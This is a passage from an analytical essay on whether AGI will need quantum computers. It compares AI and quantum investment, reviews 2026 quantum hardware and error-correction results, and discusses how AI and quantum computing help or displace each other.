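Other measurements show smaller price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning and users pay for every token. Epoch's figures also include the cost of that reasoning, but they follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article also pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell below cost.

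Zhu's result is a serious caveat to forecasts of what AI will cost users. It is weaker evidence that hardware has reached its limits, because the price per token was still falling and the extra spending came from how the models were used.

### Is there enough electricity?

Electricity is the most immediate physical limit. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for around three quarters of the increase. Slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and the packaging that joins chips together are holding back construction. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can support, and some will never open.

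These limits could delay AGI, but none of them is a law of physics that forces a switch to quantum computers. Even 1,000 terawatt-hours is only about 3% of the world's electricity, and most of the shortages are of things people know how to make but can't make fast enough. Grid operators can build more lines, and AI companies can put data centres where power is available or use what they have more efficiently.

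### What quantum computers did in 2026

Even if AI on classical chips stalled, quantum computers could take over only if they were large and reliable enough. They made progress in 2026. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits, with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. It took about 15 minutes, and the leading classical methods would have taken an impractically long time.

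The task was to draw random samples from the output of a circuit. Classical computers can easily simulate circuits that use only a limited set of operations called Clifford gates, even with thousands of qubits. Adding T gates, which are outside this set, makes the simulation much harder. All known general methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of T gates.

This let the researchers check an answer that no classical computer could reproduce. They first ran a circuit made only of Clifford gates and compared its results with a classical simulation. Then they inserted the T gates and kept the same error checks. They used both sets of results to calculate a minimum accuracy for the hard circuit. Earlier experiments had mostly tested smaller or simpler circuits and assumed that the hard ones behaved similarly.

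It was a good experiment, but the random samples have no known use in AI. The calculation was also tiny compared with useful programs. A standard method makes one Toffoli gate from four T gates, so 468 T gates are enough for 117 Toffolis. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes a few hundred Toffolis.

Quantinuum, which builds computers from trapped ions, announced a record of its own in November. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reports that the company's Helios processor achieved a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, and that fault-tolerant computers may therefore need far fewer qubits than previously thought. Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have also run two algorithms with possible uses in AI on up to 12 logical qubits: HHL, which is for linear equations, and QAOA, the optimization method behind the 8-SAT estimate. Twelve qubits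 can hold at most 4,096 numbers in their amplitudes, and a laptop can solve 4,096 linear equations in about a second.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

In its press release, IBM calls its experiment one of the world's largest demonstrations of error correction. According to its more technical account, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, extra qubits revealed errors at different points in the calculation, and the researchers kept only the runs that passed the checks. This is closer to error detection than to correction, and the difference matters a great deal for long calculations.

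To see why, suppose an ordinary computer stores each bit twice, as 00 or 11. If it later reads 01, it can detect the error but can't tell which copy is wrong, so it has to discard the result. If it stores three copies and reads 001, it can take a majority vote, change the last bit back to 0 and carry on. Quantum codes do something similar by checking whether qubits agree.

Detecting errors takes fewer qubits than correcting them, but the share of usable runs shrinks exponentially with the length of the calculation. With one error in every 1,000 operations, about 9% of runs with 2,415 operations would be free of errors. An experiment can make up for this by running the circuit more often. With 100,000 operations, the share falls to about one in 10⁴³, too few for repetition to help. These figures only illustrate the problem, since IBM's machine has its own error rates. Long calculations need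 error correction, which repairs errors as they occur.

Companies therefore don't always mean the same thing when they count logical qubits. Microsoft and the quantum computing company Qolab have proposed four conditions for counting a logical qubit as scalable. *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies these conditions to ten studies.

### How large a machine would AI need?

The length of the calculation is now a much bigger problem than the number of logical qubits. Zhao and colleagues' quantum film-review classifier needs fewer than 60 logical qubits, and IBM's experiment had 70. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the guaranteed method would have to go through the data around 100 million times. With 50,000 reviews, that would be five trillion samples, each requiring at least one operation. IBM's circuit had a few thousand operations.

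| Machine or task | Qubits | Length of calculation |
|---|---|---|
| IBM and University of Chicago experiment, 2026 | 70 logical | 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates |
| IBM's planned machine for 2029 | 200 logical | 100 million gates |
| Classifying film reviews from streamed data | Fewer than 60 logical | Up to about 5 trillion samples |
| Matching the best classical program at 8-SAT | 74 million physical | 15 hours |
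| Solving linear equations faster than classical methods | At least 33 logical | About ten days |

The last three rows come from theoretical estimates. None of them is for training a large AI model, for which the estimated running times are longer than the age of the universe.

A simple search is less demanding but still out of reach. Babbush and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to break even with one classical processor. At 170 microseconds per Toffoli gate, that is about 50 million gates in a row. If each gate failed at Quantinuum's rate of one in 200,000, the calculation would have about 250 failures.

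### What companies plan for 2030

In June 2025 IBM announced plans for a fault-tolerant quantum computer called Starling, due in 2029, with 200 logical qubits and the ability to run 100 million gates. Matching a single ordinary processor at a simple search would take 50 million Toffoli gates, which require about 200 million T gates. Starling would be far more capable than today's machines but would still fall a little short of that.

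IonQ has set a more ambitious target of two million physical qubits by 2030. Its trapped-ion qubits have lower error rates than IBM's superconducting qubits, so each logical qubit should need fewer physical ones. But trapped-ion qubits are also much slower, which is a disadvantage when competing with GPUs.

Diraq hopes to build a "utility-scale" machine, meaning one that is worth more than it costs to run, by 2031. The Datatech Times' *Diraq reaches DARPA QBI final stage with $51m funding tranche* (2026) reports that Diraq has received $51 million for this work from DARPA, the US defence research agency. A machine could meet that standard by simulating molecules and still be no use for training AI. Dzurak hopes to save energy in AI data centres within five years. To do that, the company would have to go from eight qubits to a useful machine on time, then find an AI task the machine does more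 efficiently than a GPU.

Classical AI is also improving quickly. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028. Trends like this can stop, and long software tasks with checkable answers are only part of intellectual work. But even if Dettmers is right and classical hardware stops improving by 2027, AI companies would wait about two years for IBM's 200 logical qubits. Nobody has yet shown how 200 logical qubits would help train a large model.

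## What does the small investment in quantum computing show?

The small investment in quantum computing is good evidence that AI companies don't expect to need quantum computers in the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about whether AGI will ever need them, because companies also spend little on technology that isn't ready to use.

Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI or to sell the computing power for it, and some of them run their own quantum laboratories. The argument goes that if they thought AGI needed quantum computers, they would invest heavily in them. Instead they spend vastly more on ordinary chips, so they must think AGI doesn't need quantum computers.

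### How large is the gap?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which compiles the companies' own results and forecasts. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion.

Not all of this is for AI. Google said the vast majority of its third-quarter spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI, but Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about 65% of its spending that quarter. But the totals also leave out researchers' salaries and everything that other companies build.

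The quantum total depends much more on which kinds of investment are counted. *Bit by Qubit* (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026), a report from the data company PitchBook, found that quantum computing companies raised a record $3.9 billion of venture capital in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026*, from the consulting firm McKinsey (2026), puts investment in quantum technology start-ups at $12.6 billion for the same year, 90% of it for computing. Both reports used PitchBook's data, but McKinsey's total also includes stock-market listings, share sales by companies already listed, and some government and university money.

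Ivezic (2026), who runs a quantum consultancy, calls the $12.6 billion "directionally correct but precisely wrong" in *McKinsey Quantum Technology Monitor 2026*. Ivezic points out that some money may be counted twice, that data on China is thin, and that many companies mix quantum and classical work. For example, PitchBook lists Multiverse Computing's $203 million funding round under quantum computing, but the company is best known for compressing language models that run on ordinary chips.

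Government money is even harder to count. Zabelin and Allaway found $10.2 billion of new public commitments in 2025, but $7.4 billion of that came from Japan, which will spend it over several years. They also show annual commitments rising steadily to $4.9 billion in 2024, whereas McKinsey's *Quantum technology investment hits a ‘magic moment’* shows them falling from $11.4 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

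| | 2025 | AI capital spending per dollar, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | About $410 billion | – | $720–740 billion planned |
| Venture capital for quantum computing | $3.9 billion | $105 | $1.2 billion from January to March |
| All investment in quantum technology start-ups | $12.6 billion | $33 | No comparable total yet |
| New government commitments to quantum technology | $10.2 billion, mostly spread over several years | $40 | No comparable total yet |

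The highest total for quantum computing in 2025 is about $22 billion, which combines all the government commitments with McKinsey's figure for private investment. The four companies' capital spending was 18 times that. None of the quantum totals includes what Google, IBM and Microsoft spend on their own quantum laboratories, but adding $5 billion for those would still leave a ratio of about 15 to 1.

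The gap is probably wider in 2026. If venture investment continued at its first-quarter pace, it would reach about $4.7 billion for the year, or one dollar for every $155 of planned capital spending. Quantum computing companies also raised money on the stock market, including $1.7 billion for Quantinuum in June.

### An earlier comparison

Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, made a similar comparison in *Quantum Computing*, a report for philanthropists from around 2019. He estimated that about 7,000 people worked on quantum technology research in 2015, with a combined budget of $1.5 billion. For AI in 2018, he gave about 22,000 experts and $37.5 billion in spending, which is 25 times the quantum budget, though the article he links to for the spending dates from September 2019.

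His two figures probably measure different things. The quantum budget is about $210,000 per person, which is plausible for research. The AI figure is $1.7 million per expert, so it probably includes what customers spent on AI products. It would be better to compare it with what customers spend on quantum computing. QED-C's *Expansion of funding, workforce and commercial engagement demonstrate increasing market and ecosystem* (2026), a press release from an industry consortium, puts that market at $1.4 billion in 2025. If these figures are comparable, the quantum computing market in 2025 was about a twenty-seventh the size of the AI market in 2019.

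The ratios of 25 to 1 and 33 to 1 therefore don't show that the gap has grown. But investment in both fields has clearly grown a lot. McKinsey's 2025 total is about eight times Sevilla's quantum figure, and the four companies' capital spending that year was about 11 times his AI figure. The AI boom doesn't seem to have made investors give up on quantum computing.

### What Gartner expects

In August 2026 the advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that no company would be running AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. It said no peer-reviewed result had shown a quantum advantage for AI in commercial use. It expects quantum computing for AI to remain a research project through 2030, because quantum computers will have too few logical qubits to run complete AI algorithms economically.

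Gartner advises companies to keep their quantum and AI budgets separate. Generative AI projects can pay off within 12 to 18 months, whereas quantum AI has never produced measurable value in commercial use. A shared budget makes it hard to tell which projects are working, and speculative quantum research can take money from useful AI projects. Companies that try quantum computing should choose a classical method for comparison and decide in advance when they would stop.

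Gartner also warns that vendors often use "quantum AI" to mean classical algorithms that are inspired by quantum mechanics but run on GPUs, or experiments in which a small quantum circuit performs part of the computation.

The 2028 forecast is very likely right, since even IBM's planned 200-logical-qubit machine isn't due until 2029. But it gives little evidence about what AGI will eventually need, because quantum computers could fail to run any commercial AI in 2028 and still turn out to be essential in 2040. The lack of a demonstrated advantage is also weaker evidence against quantum computing than it seems, because nobody has had a quantum computer large enough for a proper test.

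McKinsey is much more enthusiastic than Gartner. It says quantum computing has reached a "commercial tipping point" and that companies need to act now. But it expects the main uses to be in chemistry, logistics and finance, so it doesn't really contradict Gartner about AI.

### Why companies fund both

The companies that know both technologies best mostly give reasons other than building AGI for funding quantum computers. If AGI were their reason, the amount they spent would matter less.

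Google comes closest to being an exception. Sevilla reported that Google publicly justified its quantum spending by the prospect of quantum machine learning, and Neven, who leads its quantum laboratory, still expects AI and quantum computing to merge. But Google plans to spend $195–205 billion on capital projects in 2026. In the third quarter, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Google would be among the first to know if its quantum laboratory were about to make this equipment obsolete, yet it expects most of this year's purchases to remain useful until about 2032.

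When IBM announced its planned fault-tolerant quantum computer in June 2025, it named drug development, materials, chemistry and optimization as likely uses. IBM also sells access to its quantum computers over the internet, so it can earn money from them even if they contribute nothing to AGI.

Michael Stewart of M12, Microsoft's venture fund, told Zabelin and Allaway that the basic business case for quantum computing looks like the market for supercomputers: factoring, financial trading, and simulating fluids and molecules. He also said that a superintelligent AI with access to a quantum computer might find uses for it that people would miss, and that he saw no reason why quantum machines wouldn't eventually add to the scaling of AI. In the first case, the AI already exists before it gets much use out of the quantum computer. The second is a hope that quantum computers will help, which doesn't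 imply that AGI needs them.

Stewart also expects machines with between 100,000 and a million qubits to be better at every known class of calculation. That is almost certainly wrong, because more qubits don't help with tasks that have no known faster quantum algorithm, such as training a large neural network.

Nvidia has a simpler reason to invest. Quantum computers need classical chips to control them and correct their errors, so Nvidia can sell more chips if quantum computers succeed, whether or not AI ever runs on them. Zabelin and Allaway credit Nvidia with $1.6 billion of quantum investment, but this seems to be the total size of the funding rounds it joined, not the amount it paid. Its rival AMD has similar interests. When AMD announced plans to invest in the quantum computing company PsiQuantum in November, its executive Mark Papermaster said that leadership in classical computing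 was "essential to building systems at scale" (Popa, 2026, *AMD plans to invest in PsiQuantum as they team up on quantum*).

The companies that build quantum computers don't put AI first either. PsiQuantum told Zabelin and Allaway that chemistry and materials science would probably benefit first. Jan Goetz, who runs the Finnish company IQM, listed supercomputing centres and research institutions first, then finance, drugs and materials.

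The AI laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic made their biggest hardware deals of 2025 for classical chips. OpenAI signed agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Google DeepMind helped develop AlphaQubit, but that is an AI system for finding errors in quantum processors. None of this rules out quantum hardware in the laboratories' longer-term plans for AGI, which they don't publish in full.

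### What governments are paying for

China's latest five-year plan ranks quantum technology as the top future industry, ahead of AI and semiconductors, according to Zabelin and Allaway. Anyone who treats spending priorities as evidence about AGI would have to explain that ranking. But governments have reasons besides AGI to want quantum computers, such as breaking codes and keeping up with rivals. A US congressional commission on China recommended a "quantum first" goal for 2030, with targets in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science.

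Public programmes also aim for fairly small machines. The European Union's 2025 strategy calls for 100 error-corrected qubits by 2030 and thousands by 2035. France wants two prototypes with 128 logical qubits by 2030. In November 2026 the EU announced a much larger package, which Euronews reported under the headline *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (2026). Euronews' Italian edition says the fund also covers AI, so the €50 billion should not all be counted as quantum spending.

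Much of the recent money is for engineering. Hsiao (2026), in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*, reports that the US government signed final awards totaling up to $775 million with five companies in September. Nearly half goes to GlobalFoundries, a conventional chip manufacturer that also makes PsiQuantum's chips. TechSpot's *The US government is betting $300 million that quantum computing's real problem* (2026) explains that such awards pay for building components for larger, more reliable machines, not for software. The government is also being careful with its money. Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, found that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, although about half the cash depends on reaching milestones.

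Other awards are smaller. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced £140 million for 11 companies on 5 December (*Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation*, 2026).

### Is quantum computing unneeded or just unready?

These programmes fit the view that quantum computing is still immature. McKinsey says that lasers, cooling equipment, control electronics and manufacturing increasingly limit progress. Spending can relieve such shortages, but this takes time. An AI company that was sure it would need quantum computers in 2040 might reasonably buy GPUs today and let others pay for the early engineering.

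Spending has previously been a poor guide to what hardware AI needs. In 2010 companies spent almost nothing on GPUs for neural networks. Two years later, a network trained on two gaming GPUs won a major image-recognition contest, and GPUs have been central to AI ever since.

The comparison with GPUs is limited, though, because research already offered good evidence for GPUs by 2010. A team at Stanford had reported the year before that GPUs could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. No one has a similar result for quantum computers and large AI models.

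Low spending on quantum computing is weak evidence against the claim that AGI will eventually need quantum computers, but much stronger evidence against the claim that AGI will need them within five years and that AI companies know it. To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose someone starts out thinking the first claim has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, low spending today is still quite likely, say 90%, because the hardware isn't ready. If it is false, low spending is perhaps 99% likely. Learning that spending is low should then reduce the 10% to about 9%. If the second claim is true, low spending might have only a 5% chance, and the same calculation reduces 10% to less than 1%. The difference between the two claims doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

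Rising investment is no better as evidence of whether AGI needs quantum computers. McKinsey found that quantum start-ups received 6.3 times as much money in 2025 as in 2024. If low spending showed that AGI didn't need quantum computers, this increase should show that it was starting to need them. But Zabelin and Allaway attribute the increase to better error correction, competition between countries, and the arrival of large mainstream investors. Ivezic adds that big investment totals can attract more investment, because executives and investors who see them worry about missing out.

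Companies' AI budgets mostly reflect which computers they expect customers to pay for soon, and are not simply a bet on AGI. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon and Google never mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results last quarter. Amazon justified its spending plans by saying that its cloud business could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Companies can earn that kind of money from AI that falls well short of AGI.

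A change in what AI companies buy would be stronger evidence than the size of the gap. If Google cut its orders for AI chips because of results from its quantum laboratory, or an AI company signed a large contract to train its models on quantum hardware, that would be a reason to take the claim that AGI depends on quantum computing much more seriously.

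## How could progress in AI and in quantum computing help or displace each other?

AI already helps people build and program quantum computers, but quantum computers haven't yet measurably improved any AI. AI running on ordinary chips may also take over some of the chemistry calculations that quantum computers are meant for, which would weaken the commercial case for building them.

### How a neural network corrects quantum errors

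In quantum error correction, a classical program called a decoder uses repeated checks on the qubits to work out which errors have happened. Suppose a computer stores one bit as five copies in a row and compares each copy with the next. If the only mismatch is between the second and third copies, either the first two have flipped or the last three have. If each copy has a 1% chance of flipping, two flips are about 100 times as likely as three, so the decoder should flip the first two back.

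In a real machine the checks can be wrong too, and errors can spread between qubits or last for several rounds. The standard decoding method, matching, connects failed checks with the most likely chains of errors, but it only approximates the true probabilities. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns. It trains on check results from millions of simulated runs and learns to predict whether the logical qubit has flipped.

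Early neural networks weren't very good at decoding errors. *Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors* describes one that could handle codes up to distance 7 but was less accurate than matching. A code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit unnoticed. The review *Artificial intelligence for quantum computing* explains that AlphaQubit, which Google introduced in 2024, did better by training on simulated errors and then on data from a real processor. But it was too slow to correct errors during a calculation.

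Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, is much faster. *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with two kinds of layer. One carries information about each check forward in time, and the other shares information among checks across the whole code. In simulations of somewhat better hardware than today's, AlphaQubit 2 made about one logical error in 14 billion rounds at distance 23.

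Superconducting processors produce a round of error checks every microsecond, and a decoder that falls behind builds up a backlog that slows the calculation exponentially. The full AlphaQubit 2 can take nearly 100 microseconds per round. A smaller version keeps up as far as code distance 11, where its error rate is about twice that of the full version. Many operations also have to wait for the decoder's answer, which arrives after a delay.

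Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026), in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, reduced both problems by designing a network, Rapids, around the chip that runs it, an FPGA, whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular job. Each layer has its own hardware, so the layers can work on different rounds at the same time, as on an assembly line. Many of the weights are small whole numbers, so the chip can replace multiplication with shifts and additions (5*x* is 4*x* + *x*). Rapids builds on Cascade, an earlier network from Gu (2026), *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*.

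| Decoder | Largest distance | Time per round | Delay before an answer | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit 2, full version | 27 | Under 100 microseconds | Not a real-time decoder for superconducting chips | Simulations, and recorded data up to distance 7 |
| AlphaQubit 2, fast version | 11 | Under 1 microsecond | Up to 0.5–1 millisecond | Simulations, and recorded data up to distance 7 |
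| Rapids, on one FPGA | 19 | Under 1 microsecond | 20 microseconds | Simulations |

At distance 19, Rapids made 240 times fewer logical errors than union-find, the only earlier decoder known to keep up at that size. Union-find would need a distance of about 31 to do as well, which takes 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 721. For a machine with 1,000 logical qubits, Rapids would save 1.2 million physical qubits. This comparison slightly overstates Rapids' advantage, because union-find gives up a lot of accuracy for speed. Matching made nearly ten times as many errors as Rapids, and by the same arithmetic would need a distance of about 23 and 1,057 physical qubits per logical qubit to do as well. If someone made matching fast enough, Rapids would save about a third of the physical qubits instead of 62%.

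Tests on working machines have been much smaller. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) describes a neural network that corrected errors in a distance-3 code on a superconducting processor while the processor was running. The whole loop took 550 nanoseconds, of which the network used 124. Trapped-ion machines are slower, which leaves more time for decoding. Potter (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reports neural decoders for Quantinuum's Helios processor that were ten times faster than necessary.

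Companies also sell such decoders, but their headline figures need checking. NVIDIA (2026) announced Ising, a family of AI models whose decoding it described as "up to 2.5x faster and 3x more accurate" than traditional approaches. TechInformed found that the model with the 2.5-fold speed-up was only 1.11 times more accurate than matching in the benchmark NVIDIA cited.

### Tuning the machine and shortening its programs

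Quantum processors drift. A microwave pulse that flips a qubit perfectly in the morning may be slightly too strong by the afternoon, and engineers usually stop the machine to recalibrate it. That won't work for calculations that last for days. *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), by two Google laboratories, describes a program that adjusts more than 1,000 settings using the error checks themselves:

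1. Choose a batch of slightly different settings for the whole processor.
2. Run error correction with each and count how often the checks fail.
3. Move the settings towards those with fewer failures, and repeat.

Each setting affects only about 18 of the error signals on average, so the program can change many settings at once and still learn which changes helped. The program cut logical errors by about 20% on a processor that experts had already tuned. When the researchers deliberately made some settings drift, adjusting both the processor and the decoder made the error rate 3.5 times steadier.

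These were repeated short runs, but in a long calculation the program would have to try settings on the only copy of the data, and most trial settings are a little worse than the best known ones. Simulations suggest the benefit would outweigh this drawback. Tuning also can't fix every fault. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a Google processor that was calibrated by the same method but still made errors lasting many rounds. The team traced them to qubits heating into a higher energy state, and a redesigned circuit reduced the logical errors about 100-fold.

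AI agents have had larger effects on quantum software, at least where a computer can check their work. In general, nobody can check by simulation whether a circuit on more than about 40 qubits works correctly. But in many quantum programs, the parts that use the most resources are ordinary arithmetic, which never turns a definite input into a superposition. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* that a classical program can test these parts on random inputs, following one string of bits at a time. If a circuit passes 10,240 tests, it almost certainly works on at least 99% of inputs. An agent can then propose thousands of changes and keep the ones that pass.

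More than 100 people and their agents did this in an open competition, which Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe in *ECDSA.Fail*. The task was to shorten a step in Shor's attack on the signatures that protect Bitcoin. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates:

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,715 | 3.96 million | 10.75 billion |
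| Best on 26 July 2026 | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Version usable in the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |

Google had reported a score of 2.99 billion for a circuit it kept secret. The winning entry scored half that, but it solved a slightly easier problem, in which one input is ordinary data instead of a superposition. The version usable in the full attack, which is the fairer comparison, beat Google's score by about a third. Khattar and colleagues have started a similar competition for circuits used in chemistry and fusion research. They say their own agents have already improved on published designs, but they are withholding those results until the competition ends.

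### An AI finds a quantum algorithm

The quantum algorithm for lattice problems that an Anthropic model found in November 2026 is a bigger step, because it gives quantum computers something new to do. For a lattice built from a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the number of steps grows roughly as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows, but only very slowly. If the exponent were exactly log₂ *n*, a component of size 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps.

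The same simple formula gives only 2⁶⁴ steps for *n* = 256, the size used in current US encryption standards, but it leaves out constants and the number of components, both of which greatly affect the result. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks would be much faster, and even they are impractical. Stronger versions of the standards add components but keep *n* at 256, while the algorithm's advantage appears only as *n* grows.

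The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but can't yet tell whether improvements will threaten real systems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who already use the standards to change nothing for now.

AI could just as easily reduce the advantage of quantum computers by finding better classical algorithms. CIRG mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks rely on an OpenAI result that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are. It is too early to say which kind of discovery will be more common.

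### Could quantum computers make AI better?

The most plausible route is through chemistry and materials. A molecule's behaviour depends largely on the energy of its electrons. A quantum computer can calculate this energy by preparing an approximation of the electrons' state and simulating how it evolves. The amplitudes of a state with energy *E* rotate at a rate proportional to *E*, so measuring the rate gives the energy. Chemists want an error below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, because at room temperature an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of ten.

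AI models for chemistry could learn from such calculations. At present they mostly learn from density functional theory, a fast classical approximation that uses the overall density of electrons instead of tracking how each electron affects the others. In 2025 Meta and its partners released the results of more than 100 million density functional theory calculations, which had taken about six billion processor-hours. A neural network trained on them gives similar answers around 10,000 times faster, but it also learns the approximation's errors. More accurate examples from a quantum computer could correct those errors.

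A quantum computer could produce far fewer examples. A well-known estimate from 2021 is that a machine with about four million physical qubits would need nearly four days to calculate one energy for the iron–molybdenum cluster that bacteria use to make ammonia. At that speed, it would do about 90 calculations a year. Newer algorithms are faster and most molecules are simpler, but it would still make sense to save the quantum computer for cases that classical methods get wrong. Examples from those cases might produce a better AI for chemists, but it's hard to see how they would help an AI to write, plan or do mathematics.

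Better chips would help every kind of AI. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, ask whether quantum simulation of materials could improve ordinary computers, but leave the question open. There are two reasons to expect little from this soon. First, classical methods already describe silicon fairly well, because its electrons interact in relatively simple ways. Quantum computers would be more useful for exotic materials, such as those that switch abruptly between insulating and conducting. Second, a promising material takes a long time to reach production. Intel began selling chips with hafnium-based insulation in 2007, after about a decade of research. If researchers used a quantum computer to find an equally good material in 2030, it might not reach AI data centres until around 2040.

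So far nobody has improved a chip this way, or trained a leading AI model on data from a quantum computer. Both remain hopes.

### What the links to GPUs do

Engineers have connected quantum processors directly to GPUs, the chips that run AI. NVIDIA introduced a connection called NVQLink in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases open AI models for quantum computing tasks*. In December 2026, Quantinuum reported using NVQLink to link its 98-qubit Helios processor to a GPU that decoded errors during a calculation.

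The experiment used a code that stores eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. A surface code of the same distance would take 72, but the denser code is harder to decode. In *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, Rehman (2026) reports that the processor had to wait at seven points for the GPU's result to determine its next step, which made 128 possible routes through the calculation. In a separate test, decoding cut the error rate 15-fold, from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, although about half of all 100-layer runs would still contain an error. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) adds that the team did the final decoding for its most complicated test afterwards.

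The GPU was helping the quantum computer here, and the link did not speed up AI. The GPU was not running an AI model either. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes the decoder as a conventional algorithm that passes estimates of the likely errors back and forth between checks. Neural decoders look better for large, fast machines, but this is some evidence that quantum computing doesn't strictly need them.

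The classical hardware also uses electricity, which matters if quantum computers are supposed to save energy in data centres. Rapids runs on an FPGA that draws about 250 watts. At one FPGA per logical qubit, 1,000 logical qubits would need about 250 kilowatts for decoding alone. Jin and colleagues estimate that a custom chip would draw 10 watts, which would cut the total to 10 kilowatts.

### Can AI do the chemistry instead?

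Inferse's *Will AI Eat Quantum Computing's Lunch?* (2024) argues that AI is already being used in drug discovery, materials and finance, fields that people once expected to need quantum computers. This is true, but it is weak evidence that AI will displace quantum computing, because "drug discovery" includes many tasks. Most of them, such as predicting whether a drug will be toxic, never looked like good problems for a quantum computer. The important question is whether neural networks can calculate how electrons behave.

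They can do this without learning from examples. Take 100 tiny magnets that each point up or down. Their quantum state has 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, too many to store. In 2017 Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer showed that a neural network could stand in for the list. It takes an arrangement *x* of the magnets as input and returns an amplitude ψ(*x*), so a computer has to store only the network's weights. The energy of the state is

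$$E = \sum_x p(x)\sum_{x'} H_{xx'}\,\frac{\psi(x')}{\psi(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{|\psi(x)|^2}{\sum_{y}|\psi(y)|^2}$$

where the numbers $H_{xx'}$ come from the laws of physics and are nearly all zero. The program estimates *E* by averaging over a sample of likely arrangements, and then changes the weights to lower it. No state can have less energy than the true lowest-energy state, so a lower exact energy is always a closer approximation to the true one.

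For example, suppose that for a single magnet $H_{xx'}$ is −1 between up and down and zero otherwise. If the network gives "up" an amplitude of 1 and "down" an amplitude of ½, the energy is −0.8. Making the amplitudes equal lowers the energy to −1, the minimum.

In 2020 David Pfau and colleagues at DeepMind used a similar approach for electrons in molecules. Their network, FermiNet, predicted the energy of a nitrogen molecule as its two atoms move apart considerably more accurately than coupled cluster, a standard high-accuracy method. This is a hard test because the electrons become strongly entangled as the bond breaks. But a nitrogen molecule has only 14 electrons, and these networks need a lot of computation for large molecules.

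Networks trained on examples handle much larger systems, if the examples are accurate. Microsoft's Skala, released in 2025, uses a network for the one part of density functional theory that nobody knows exactly. Microsoft trained it on slower, more accurate classical calculations, and it predicts the energy needed to break up small molecules to about the accuracy chemists want.

### Where classical AI still struggles

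A small neural network can represent some highly entangled states because they have a simple pattern. The signs of the amplitudes are often a bigger problem than entanglement. For example, suppose three magnets form a triangle, and each pair has lower energy when its two magnets point in opposite directions. All three pairs can't do so at once, and in large grids of such triangles the amplitudes can have an irregular pattern of positive and negative signs. These patterns are hard for networks to learn, and a wrong sign makes amplitudes reinforce each other when they should cancel. Some models of high-temperature superconductors present similar difficulties.

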